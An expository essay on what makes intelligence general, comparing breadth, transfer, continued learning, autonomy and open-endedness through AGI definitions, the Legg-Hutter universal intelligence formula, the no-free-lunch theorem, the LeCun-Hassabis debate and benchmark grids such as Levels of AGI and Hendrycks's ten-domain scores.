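# What Makes Intelligence General: Breadth, Transfer, Learning, Autonomy and Open-Endedness

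## Narrow and general intelligence: the question and five candidate criteria

The best chess engines, which are programs that choose chess moves, beat every human player but can do nothing else. A person who plays chess badly can usually cook a meal, follow an argument, and learn a new trade. Researchers call the engine's intelligence narrow and the person's general. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, draws the same contrast. It says that human intelligence covers cooking, reading, arguing and mathematics, while AI researchers have typically kept to one domain at a time. It adds that very few people are equally good at everything.

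What does the weak chess player have that the engine lacks? People have proposed five answers, and "generality" here means whatever the right answer identifies.

The obvious answer is breadth, the range of different tasks on which a system reaches a stated level of performance. The person can do thousands of things passably, while the engine can do only one. Another answer is transfer, which means using what one learned on some tasks to do well on different ones. Someone who can cook at home can usually manage in a stranger's kitchen without further training. A third possible answer is learning that continues after the system is built. A person can take up plumbing at forty and still have the skill at fifty, whereas a conventional engine's abilities stay the same from its first game to its last.

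Autonomy, the fourth candidate, concerns acting without direction. The engine does nothing until someone gives it a position, whereas the person gets hungry, decides to cook, and carries out the plan without instructions. The person shows both operational autonomy, which is the ability to work for a long time without step-by-step direction, and goal autonomy, which is the ability to set one's own goals. The last candidate, open-endedness, means continuing without limit to produce things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. For example, a cook who has mastered the known dishes can invent a new one that other cooks can then learn.

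### Some terms from machine learning

A task is a piece of work, such as winning a game or translating a letter, with some way of telling success from failure. A domain is a family of tasks that share rules or subject matter, such as chess, French or plumbing. No sharp rule separates one domain from the next, which is a problem whenever someone claims that a skill has transferred between them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

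A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that store what the model has learned and determine which output follows from each input. Training sets the weights. In the most common form of training, the developer runs the model on a huge number of examples, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Retraining means changing the weights again in a separate run. Between runs the weights normally stay fixed, however many people use the model. The context changes from one use to the next. It is the material in the model's current input, such as instructions, documents, and the conversation so far. A model can pick up a task from its context alone, which researchers call in-context learning.

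An agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. Many current AI agents consist of a model and a harness, the software that feeds the model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

Suppose somebody invents a new card game. A conventional chess engine cannot play it until a programmer writes what is essentially a new program. A language model that reads the rules in its context may play decently at once, then retain nothing after the conversation ends. If the software around the model saves notes on strategy and adds them to the context next time, the whole system improves without any change to the model's weights. A developer may also retrain the model on ten thousand recorded games. People would say "the AI learned the game" in all three language model cases, although the first changes only the current context, the second adds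 stored notes, and the third changes the weights.

The same distinctions apply to robots. According to *Physical AI* (2026), robots can be highly capable within the range of jobs that their training and engineering anticipated, but a new demand typically requires new data, retraining or redesign. Some new situations require only transfer. If a container has a narrower opening than usual, the robot may find a new grasp by planning with what it already knows. It needs new learning only when its knowledge and skills both fall short. *Physical AI* also counts the demonstrations, feedback and manual adjustments that people supply for a new task among the resources used to adapt, so their help is not mistaken for the robot's own ability.

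### Where the question came from

The question is older than computers. In 1637, Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* proposed two tests for telling a machine in human shape from a real person. The first was conversation. A machine might utter words when touched in a particular place, but it could not arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it. The second was range. Descartes thought such a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, because each of its actions needs its own arrangement of parts, while reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion. His equivalent of the chess engine was a clock, which measures time more exactly than any person can, though nobody takes that as a sign of reason. He judged animals that outdo us at particular actions in the same way.

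That argument makes two claims. The first, offered as evidence, is that a machine's performance is patchy. The second explains the patchiness by a difference in construction, since a machine needs a separate mechanism for each action while humans use a single instrument for all of them. Descartes thought it practically impossible for any machine to have enough special-purpose parts to cover the whole of life, but he did not say what we should conclude if somebody built one that did.

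Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon tried to build a single program that could solve many kinds of problems. Their General Problem Solver, which they described in Computers and Automation (1959), grew out of an earlier program that proved theorems in logic using methods closely tied to logic. The new program represented any problem in terms of objects and operators. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves, while in a proof, the objects are theorems and the operators are rules of inference. Its main method was means-ends analysis. The program found a difference between the current object and the goal, then looked for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator did not yet apply, the program set a subgoal of making it apply. They illustrated this with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which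 a car can change, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop to ask for one.

They called the program "general" because its problem-solving methods were separate from the subject matter, and the same methods served for logic and for trigonometry. But they had to supply the subject matter themselves. For logic, they gave the program its objects, twelve operators, a list of possible differences between two expressions, a ranking of those differences by difficulty, and a table showing which operators affect which differences. (They thought it would not be hard to have the program work out that table.) They had therefore done much of what a person does on meeting a new kind of problem before the program started.

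John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, chose generality as the topic of his 1971 Turing Award lecture but could not write a version that satisfied him. A draft from that August, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), contrasts programs for particular activities, such as chess, with a general AI able to tackle any problem that a human can. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), McCarthy called the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever". He judged that the General Problem Solver had failed as a general solver because problems do not usually come as expressions to transform, and because most of the knowledge needed to solve them does not fit into rules for transforming expressions. He credited it, however, as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the domain.

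McCarthy's 1986 diagnosis is more specific than his 1971 goal. One symptom of lacking generality, he wrote, is that a small addition to the idea of a program often forces a complete rewrite, beginning with the data structures. Another is that nobody knew how to build a store of common sense that any program could consult. MYCIN, a medical program, had many rules for inferring which bacterium was making a patient ill but no way to express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. The rewriting symptom concerns how hard it is to extend a system to something new, which is closer to transfer and learning than to the breadth described in the 1971 goal.

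Chess meanwhile lost its standing as a test. In 1958 Newell and his colleagues had written that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not play checkers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote in a chapter on the ethics of AI that researchers agreed almost universally that machines still fell short of people in some critical sense, despite having beaten them in many specific domains. The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, came into use in the 2000s as a name for what was missing, though it did not specify what that was.

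### Doing, learning, and which tasks count

By 2026 there were enough definitions of AGI that several authors had tried to sort them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv, 2026) sorts them along two axes. The first is whether a system must be able to do tasks out of the box or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The paper goes on to argue that human intelligence is itself specialized and that "general" is the wrong goal for the field, but the classification is useful whether or not one accepts that argument.

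OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition belongs at the "do" end, and its scope is important human tasks. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson made a similar proposal in 2005, which was to test whether machines could perform the jobs people are paid to do. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) ask for the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which is also about doing but covers human thinking generally, paid or unpaid. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition is at the far end of the scope axis because it includes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. François Chollet (2019) gives the clearest "learn" definition, since he measures how efficiently a system acquires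 new skills, not how many it already has.

The result of Nilsson's test depends heavily on the first axis, whether we judge people by what they can do today or by what they could learn. MIRI's *What is AGI?*, a 2013 explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a vocational exam for every economically important job and says it is doubtful that any single person could pass a long list of them. But many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a lifetime training for each.

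The line between doing and learning is not always clear. *Levels of AGI*, a framework from Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by performance and breadth, but it counts learning new skills among the tasks that a general system performs, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that definitions based on learning seldom specify what learning is, and asks whether picking up a task from a prompt counts. A model that read the rules of the card game and played well would pass or fail depending on the answer.

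The scope axis is also imprecise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that OpenAI's wording does not specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means. It also argues that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differences in definition. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the Charter to 2018 and reports that newer principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, give AGI less prominence and focus more on the effects of AI today.

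This map has no axis for two of the five criteria, autonomy and open-endedness. The Charter's definition begins with "highly autonomous", but neither axis shows whether a system works unsupervised or sets its own goals. They also don't show whether a system would go on to find something new once it had learned what there was to learn. Transfer and continued learning are both at the "learn" end, although a robot that replans its grasp for a narrow opening has done something different from one that acquires a skill and keeps it.

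### How the criteria come apart

Healthy adult humans have all five properties, which is probably why one word has served for all of them, but a machine can have some without the others. MIRI's explainer describes a "Kludge AI" that a team might make by bolting the best narrow programs together. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, which is also roughly true of any given person. MIRI still did not consider it generally intelligent, because it would not necessarily transfer what it learned in one domain to another or cope with fairly arbitrary new problems. Descartes had accepted that machines could match or beat people at some things and fail at others, but he thought it practically impossible for a machine to have enough special-purpose parts to cope with everything in life. Anyone who takes breadth as the criterion has to say how much of that range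 a Kludge AI would have to cover to count as generally intelligent.

Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, makes the same distinction in general terms. Some researchers use "general" for systems that solve a wide range of problems, others for systems that solve problems their developers did not foresee. A system can meet the first description without learning anything, because programmers can tell it what to do. Xu considers both necessary but neither sufficient. He also holds that a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence only during training, before its weights are fixed. Someone who counts in-context learning as learning would reject this claim for today's language models.

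Learning can also occur with almost no breadth. McCarthy recounts an early experiment by R. M. Friedberg, who represented behavior as a computer program and had the machine learn by randomly changing the program and testing the result. The representation was completely general, since a program can express any behavior a computer is capable of, but the method learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another.

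Autonomy and breadth can also occur separately. According to the MIRI explainer, an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken a self-driving car for a sign of AGI, since it acts by itself, at speed, in the real world. Google got its car to work partly by mapping almost every road in the country in great detail beforehand. The car had high operational autonomy but only one skill. A language model that answers questions on law, cookery and algebra but sits idle between questions has breadth and little autonomy.

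*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that generality is a composite of breadth, adaptation, transfer, robustness and limits on resources, and that no single-sentence definition will capture it. Even if that is right, one component could still matter most for a given purpose. The choice of definition affects whether actual systems count as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) took the claim that current generative models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition. The claim held under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the DeepMind levels, the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, or Chollet's skill-acquisition measure, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that the systems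 were replacing labor. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so the claim could now meet some of the definitions it failed.

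## General over which tasks: all possible, all human or all important

We cannot apply any of the five criteria until we specify which tasks count. A system is broad only relative to some set of tasks, and a requirement that it learn new skills must specify which skills. There are three main candidates: every task that a computer could in principle set, the tasks that humans can do or learn, and the tasks that matter to someone. These ranges overlap but differ. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence matters a great deal, yet nobody can do it by eye. Balancing a spoon on one's nose is a human skill of no importance. Reciting one particular string of a trillion random digits is a computable task, but no human could do it and it matters to no one.

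### All computable tasks

Legg and Hutter chose the widest range. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned their definition of intelligence, achieving goals in many environments, into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going, and the agent answers with an action. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern. The agent's universal intelligence is:

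Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent π is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened, and the environment μ is a rule that produces the next observation and reward. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance, provided the total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. That length depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter fix a "reference machine", an idealized computer on which all the programs run. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.

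Some weighting is unavoidable, because equal weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to one. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but intelligence tests mark 10 as correct. Legg and Hutter's weights similarly favor agents that prefer the simpler explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

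Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the agent earns reward by pressing "up", and the shortest program for this environment is 2 bits long. In the second, which takes 3 bits, the agent earns reward by pressing a different button from last time. The third is chess, which we assume takes 10 bits, though a real chess program would be far longer and so have far less weight. The agents are a chess specialist, a simple learner that tracks which button has earned the most reward, and a better learner that also remembers its last press. The rewards below are invented.

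| Environment | Weight | Chess specialist | Simple learner | Better learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "up" | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternate buttons | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The specialist earns about a thousandth of a point for perfect chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. The formula measures performance, but learning also raises the score, because the agent has to work out from experience which environment it is in.

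### Objections to the formula

The formula cannot be computed, because no program can find the value of K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition, not a test. They suggest estimating the score by sampling environments, or replacing K with a measure that also accounts for running time. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and noted that building a practical test was "not straightforward". This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a score, but the quantity can still be well defined.

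The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem. Changing the machine alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, because each machine can run a translator program for the other. But each extra bit halves a task's weight, so a few bits can matter a lot. Suppose a different machine has a one-bit command for chess, while the two button games take 4 and 5 bits. The weights become 1/2 for chess and 1/16 and 1/32 for the button games. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the two learners score about 0.07 and 0.08, which reverses the ranking even though no agent has changed its behavior.

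Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals can be arbitrarily extreme. They studied AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. Whatever AIXI's first action is, there is an environment in which that action leads to "hell", with zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", with full reward forever. Another reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, the same AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, its score is arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine.

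These machines are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But it is hard to say which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt to identify them by how easily machines simulate one another, which failed because the probability distribution it needed does not exist. Requiring a short translator to some agreed machine doesn't help either, since someone still has to choose that machine. In practice, then, using the widest range of tasks doesn't avoid human judgment about which tasks count most, as it was supposed to, because choosing the machine involves that judgment.

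### The no-free-lunch theorem

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence is impossible. David Wolpert and William Macready published the version for search in 1997. It concerns a finite set of points, each with a hidden value from a finite set. A search algorithm examines one point at a time, never repeats a point, and may use everything it has seen to choose the next. The theorem is that any two such algorithms have the same average performance over all possible assignments of values to points, if every assignment counts equally. This is true however one scores the values they find.

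Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, use a sharper version, in which the algorithms tie on a given set of assignments if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that for any assignment in the set, every reshuffling of its values among the points is also in the set.

A small example shows how this works. Two drillers are looking for water at three spots in a row, A, B and C, each either wet (1) or dry (0). Both start at A. If A is dry, one drills next at B and the other at C. The table shows how many holes each needs to find water.

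| A, B, C | A, then B, then C | A, then C, then B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Across the eight cases, each driller succeeds on the first hole in four, on the second in two, on the third in one, and not at all in one. A cleverer plan would not help, because when all eight cases are equally likely, a dry hole at A gives no information about B or C.

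Now suppose the ground changes at most once along the row, which rules out 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Of the six remaining cases, the driller who goes to the far end finds water within two holes in five, and the one who goes next door does so in four. They no longer tie because the set is no longer closed under permutation. For example, swapping the last two values of 0, 0, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, which has been ruled out.

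The No Free Lunch theorem rules out a method that beats the alternatives without any assumption about the problems it will meet. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates the strength of this result with cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method predicts held-out data best. Choosing the method that predicts *worst* does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Hardly any scientist would do that, so scientists must be assuming something about the world, although Wolpert points out that nobody has managed to state the assumption formally.

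The theorem rarely applies once problems have structure. Igel and Toussaint counted the sets of problems that meet its condition, which is being closed under permutation. With eight points and two possible values, their formula gives 511 such sets out of roughly 10^77. That count alone proves little, since real problems do not come from sets picked at random. Their better argument is that in many real problems, neighboring points cannot differ by the largest possible amount. A set with that limit is never closed under permutation, because some reshuffling would put the highest and lowest values side by side.

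Wolpert cautions those who dismiss the theorem on these grounds that knowing the world has structure does not show which algorithm suits it. If wet and dry spots tended to alternate, the driller who tried the adjacent spot would do better. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on.

The same reasoning applies to intelligence. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, contrasts two starting points. If every possible output of a problem is equally likely, no method is better than any other on average, and general intelligence is impossible. If tasks are programs, they cannot all be weighted equally, and some agents can be better than others in general. Legg and Hutter treat tasks as programs, and reply to critics that the no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not apply to their measure. Wolpert would say that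 they have made an assumption about which problems are likely, which the theorem allows. We therefore cannot use the theorem to settle whether general intelligence exists without first deciding how to weight the tasks.

### Are humans general?

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued about this in public. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) gives more of his reasoning, which is that humans are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many problems we cannot imagine.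 His example was chess, which humans play badly because they lack the memory to explore enough lines of play.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system must specialize to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximations of Turing machines, which are idealized computers with unlimited memory. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

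Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in February 2026 that the brain can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Even if it is roughly a Turing machine, which they do not think is obvious, its memory, time and attention are finite. They say we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. They add to the chess example that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

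The chess example is true, but it concerns how well people play rather than how many things they can do. Breadth always depends on the level of performance required. If that level is set by the best specialized machine, people fail at chess, and no single system is likely to be broad. If it is set by a competent club player, a great many people could reach it with practice. Echolocation, which the paper mentions in passing, is a better example because bats use it at a level humans cannot reach.

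The claim about the tiny sliver is also true, and simple counting supports it. Some tasks require a yes-or-no answer for each combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs. A typical task of this kind has no pattern, so mastering it means storing a separate answer for each of the 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30 bits. No brain or computer ever built could hold that much. The argument therefore applies to every physical system, not just to humans. We are also partly aware of these blind spots, since anyone can describe such a task in a sentence and work out that they could never learn it.

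The central question is whether an intelligence has to cover most *possible* tasks to be general. Goldfeder and colleagues think it does, and regard any definition restricted to a subset of tasks as a contradiction in terms. Ordinary usage is less strict. We call a hospital general if it treats most of the illnesses its patients have, even though it doesn't treat every possible illness. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a similar argument that we can recognize clear cases without exact boundaries, and that humans are a clear case of general intelligence while a pocket calculator is not.

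Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none left for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but arithmetic, once learned, can be used for shopping, carpentry and navigation with little extra energy. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. The argument is therefore strong only for unrelated tasks.

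Hassabis's distinction is sound, but it isn't enough for his argument because the range of tasks is the same in both cases. Universal intelligence is about how well a system *performs* across all computable environments, whereas he is asking what a system could *learn*. On universal intelligence, LeCun has unexpected support from Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that much of the human brain is set up to process input from human senses, and wondered whether people would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms.

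Allowing unlimited time and memory also makes the test too easy. Legg and Hutter observe that, in the very long run, trying vast numbers of possible solutions can succeed without much intelligence. A brute-force search might therefore pass the test without having what the weak chess player has and the chess engine lacks. The comparison with Turing machines has a similar weakness. A person with enough paper and patience can follow any program, but following somebody else's program is different from learning the task. The rejoinder about finite resources is right on this point.

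Hassabis's remark about the 747 is more persuasive than the appeal to Turing machines. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Nobody evolved to design aircraft or do calculus. If those tasks fall within the range because they draw on evolved abilities such as planning and spatial reasoning, the range is enormous, and "specialized" is an odd word for human ability. However, a 747 is the work of thousands of people with tools and inherited knowledge, so it is weaker evidence about any single brain.

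### The tasks that matter

Goldfeder and colleagues propose that AI should aim at all human tasks plus any others that have utility, with speed of adaptation as the measure. This range extends beyond what people can do to tasks such as predicting protein structures, but it excludes computable tasks with no use, such as memorizing patternless tables. It is an attractive range for anyone who wants AI to be useful. However, Goldfeder and colleagues do not define "utility", and they mention economic value and societal agreement only as possibilities.

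Economic value is the easier of these to measure, but it shifts as technology changes. People were once paid to do calculations by hand, until machines made that work almost worthless. A range of tasks based on paid work would have dropped arithmetic just as machines became able to do it. It would also leave out unpaid work such as raising one's own children. Societal agreement avoids both problems, but someone must decide whose agreement counts and what to do when societies disagree.

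### What a human-relative range gains and loses

Restricting the range to tasks humans can do or learn has practical advantages. People can take the same tests as the machine, so its scores can be compared with theirs. The restriction excludes patternless tasks without requiring anyone to calculate Kolmogorov complexity, because people cannot do them either. It also fits the contrast between the chess engine and the weak chess player.

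The range of tasks humans can do is still vague, because it depends on which humans are counted and whether it includes what they could learn in a lifetime or do with tools. Anyone who defines generality by this range should settle these points, since a machine could match a typical adult and still fall far short of all human experts combined.

The range also excludes abilities that people lack, so a machine that added echolocation to every human skill would count as no more general than one with only the human skills. This may not matter much for comparing today's systems with people, but it makes the range a poor measure of generality in systems that go well beyond us.

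Human tests can be unreliable evidence about machines even when generality is defined over human tasks. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests rest on the assumption that the person taking them is more than a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. A computer could be just such a collection, and might score respectably while being nearly useless at anything else.

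## Breadth: how many kinds of task a system can do

Breadth is the easiest of the five criteria to measure. Researchers can choose a range of tasks and a standard of performance, then see how much of the range a system covers. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that sets out Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, defines generality this way.

How well a system must do a task for it to count matters for language models, as it did for human chess players. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss almost any topic and do many kinds of task in many languages. Morris and colleagues replied that if a model writes code or does mathematics unreliably, those tasks should not yet count toward its breadth.

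### A grid of levels

Morris and colleagues therefore rate performance and generality separately. Their grid has six levels of performance, each with a narrow and a general column.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
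| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants | none yet |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | none yet |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of people fluent in English. To be rated in the general column, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on a few. Being able to do physical tasks would make a system more general, but AGI doesn't require it. Autonomy has a separate scale.

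The entries date from September 2023, and today's models are much stronger. The leading language models were then Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made them "Emerging AGI" overall.

The grid does not specify which tasks make up the "wide range" that a general system must cover. Morris and colleagues also hesitate to say what share of those tasks a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people also perform unevenly across tasks and we still call them generally intelligent.

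### Ten domains and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. They mainly used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as mentally scanning a space, at the bottom.

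Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad domains from this map and give each ten points out of 100, divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to an unstated rule. For each ability they describe tasks and give sample questions. A person then uses the best tests available at the time to judge whether the AI can do the tasks, and adds up the points. They count a score of 100% as AGI.

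| Domain | Examples of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | finding typos, finding a fact in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | planning a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | reversing a list, following a long film | 2 | 4 |
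| Long-term memory storage | recalling the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | rotating a shape mentally, drawing a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

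Many of the questions are easy for people. One tests whether a system invents facts by asking for the key strategy behind Napoleon's victory in South Africa, where he never campaigned. GPT-5 scored zero on avoiding such errors.

Hendrycks and colleagues call these profiles "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, though the zero for memory matters more for the criterion of continued learning than for breadth. Its scores are also uneven within domains. In auditory processing, it got full marks for transcribing speech and none for a skill that includes hearing whether two made-up words rhyme.

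They warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have no lasting memory, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition requires parity across the profile, so a system fails if it is weak in a single domain. The definition also doesn't make clear whether performing well only when prompted is enough.

The scores are out of date. The web page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the project lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and as late as November 2026 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more careful procedure, in which the test questions are unpublished and a representative sample of adults takes the same tests as the AI systems under the same conditions, but the paper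 profiles only hypothetical systems. The 57% therefore describes one model from 2025 and does not measure how much progress remains.

### The case for breadth alone

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluations of AI need to measure only breadth. Researchers who test models for "intelligence" usually assume that some fixed set of tasks reveals it, and that it is a real trait that explains success on those tasks. Dhar and colleagues think both assumptions are unsupported. They point out that models rank differently on puzzle tests of intelligence than they do by users' preferences. They would rather measure how well and how reliably a model performs across many tasks, because that is what its users need to know.

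Their formal definition is an average:

E(M) = the expected value of f(M, t), for a task t drawn at random from Q

Here f(M, t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. Suppose a robot scores 0.9 at handball, 0.6 at badminton and 0.3 at polo. If the three sports are equally likely, its generality is the average, 0.6. The formula doesn't refer to a fixed test set or a hidden trait, so the argument is right at least that one can measure breadth without assuming either.

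Dhar and colleagues try to reinforce it with a story about three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimizes for all three sports. The second prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all the sports and fails because their demands conflict. The story assumes that the first engineer succeeds, but conflicting demands would also be a problem for that engineer, whose robot has only one body and one controller.

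They also argue that an average isn't enough. Two models can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so an evaluation has to measure how success changes with difficulty. They therefore introduce a second measure, which they also call generality, defined as the inverse of how widely a model's successes spread over levels of difficulty. It is an odd measure of breadth, because if one model solves everything up to difficulty 1 and another solves everything up to difficulty 2, the weaker model scores about 3.5 and the stronger one about 1.2.

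Their last argument is statistical. If tasks are drawn independently from Q, testing a model on a hundred of them instead of one cuts the error in estimating its average to about a tenth. This is a good reason to test on many tasks, but it doesn't show that a high average is what makes an intelligence general. To find out whether it is, we need to look at systems that have breadth but seem to lack something else.

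### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes such a machine. Two parties could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because the language has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed. A huge team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what somebody's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next line. When the user answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

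This machine has great breadth. It can do anything a person can do by typing for an hour, including translating a letter, explaining a tax form and playing chess by naming moves. If the user teaches it a new card game, it will even seem to learn, because the tape contains the replies a quick learner would have given. Yet Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

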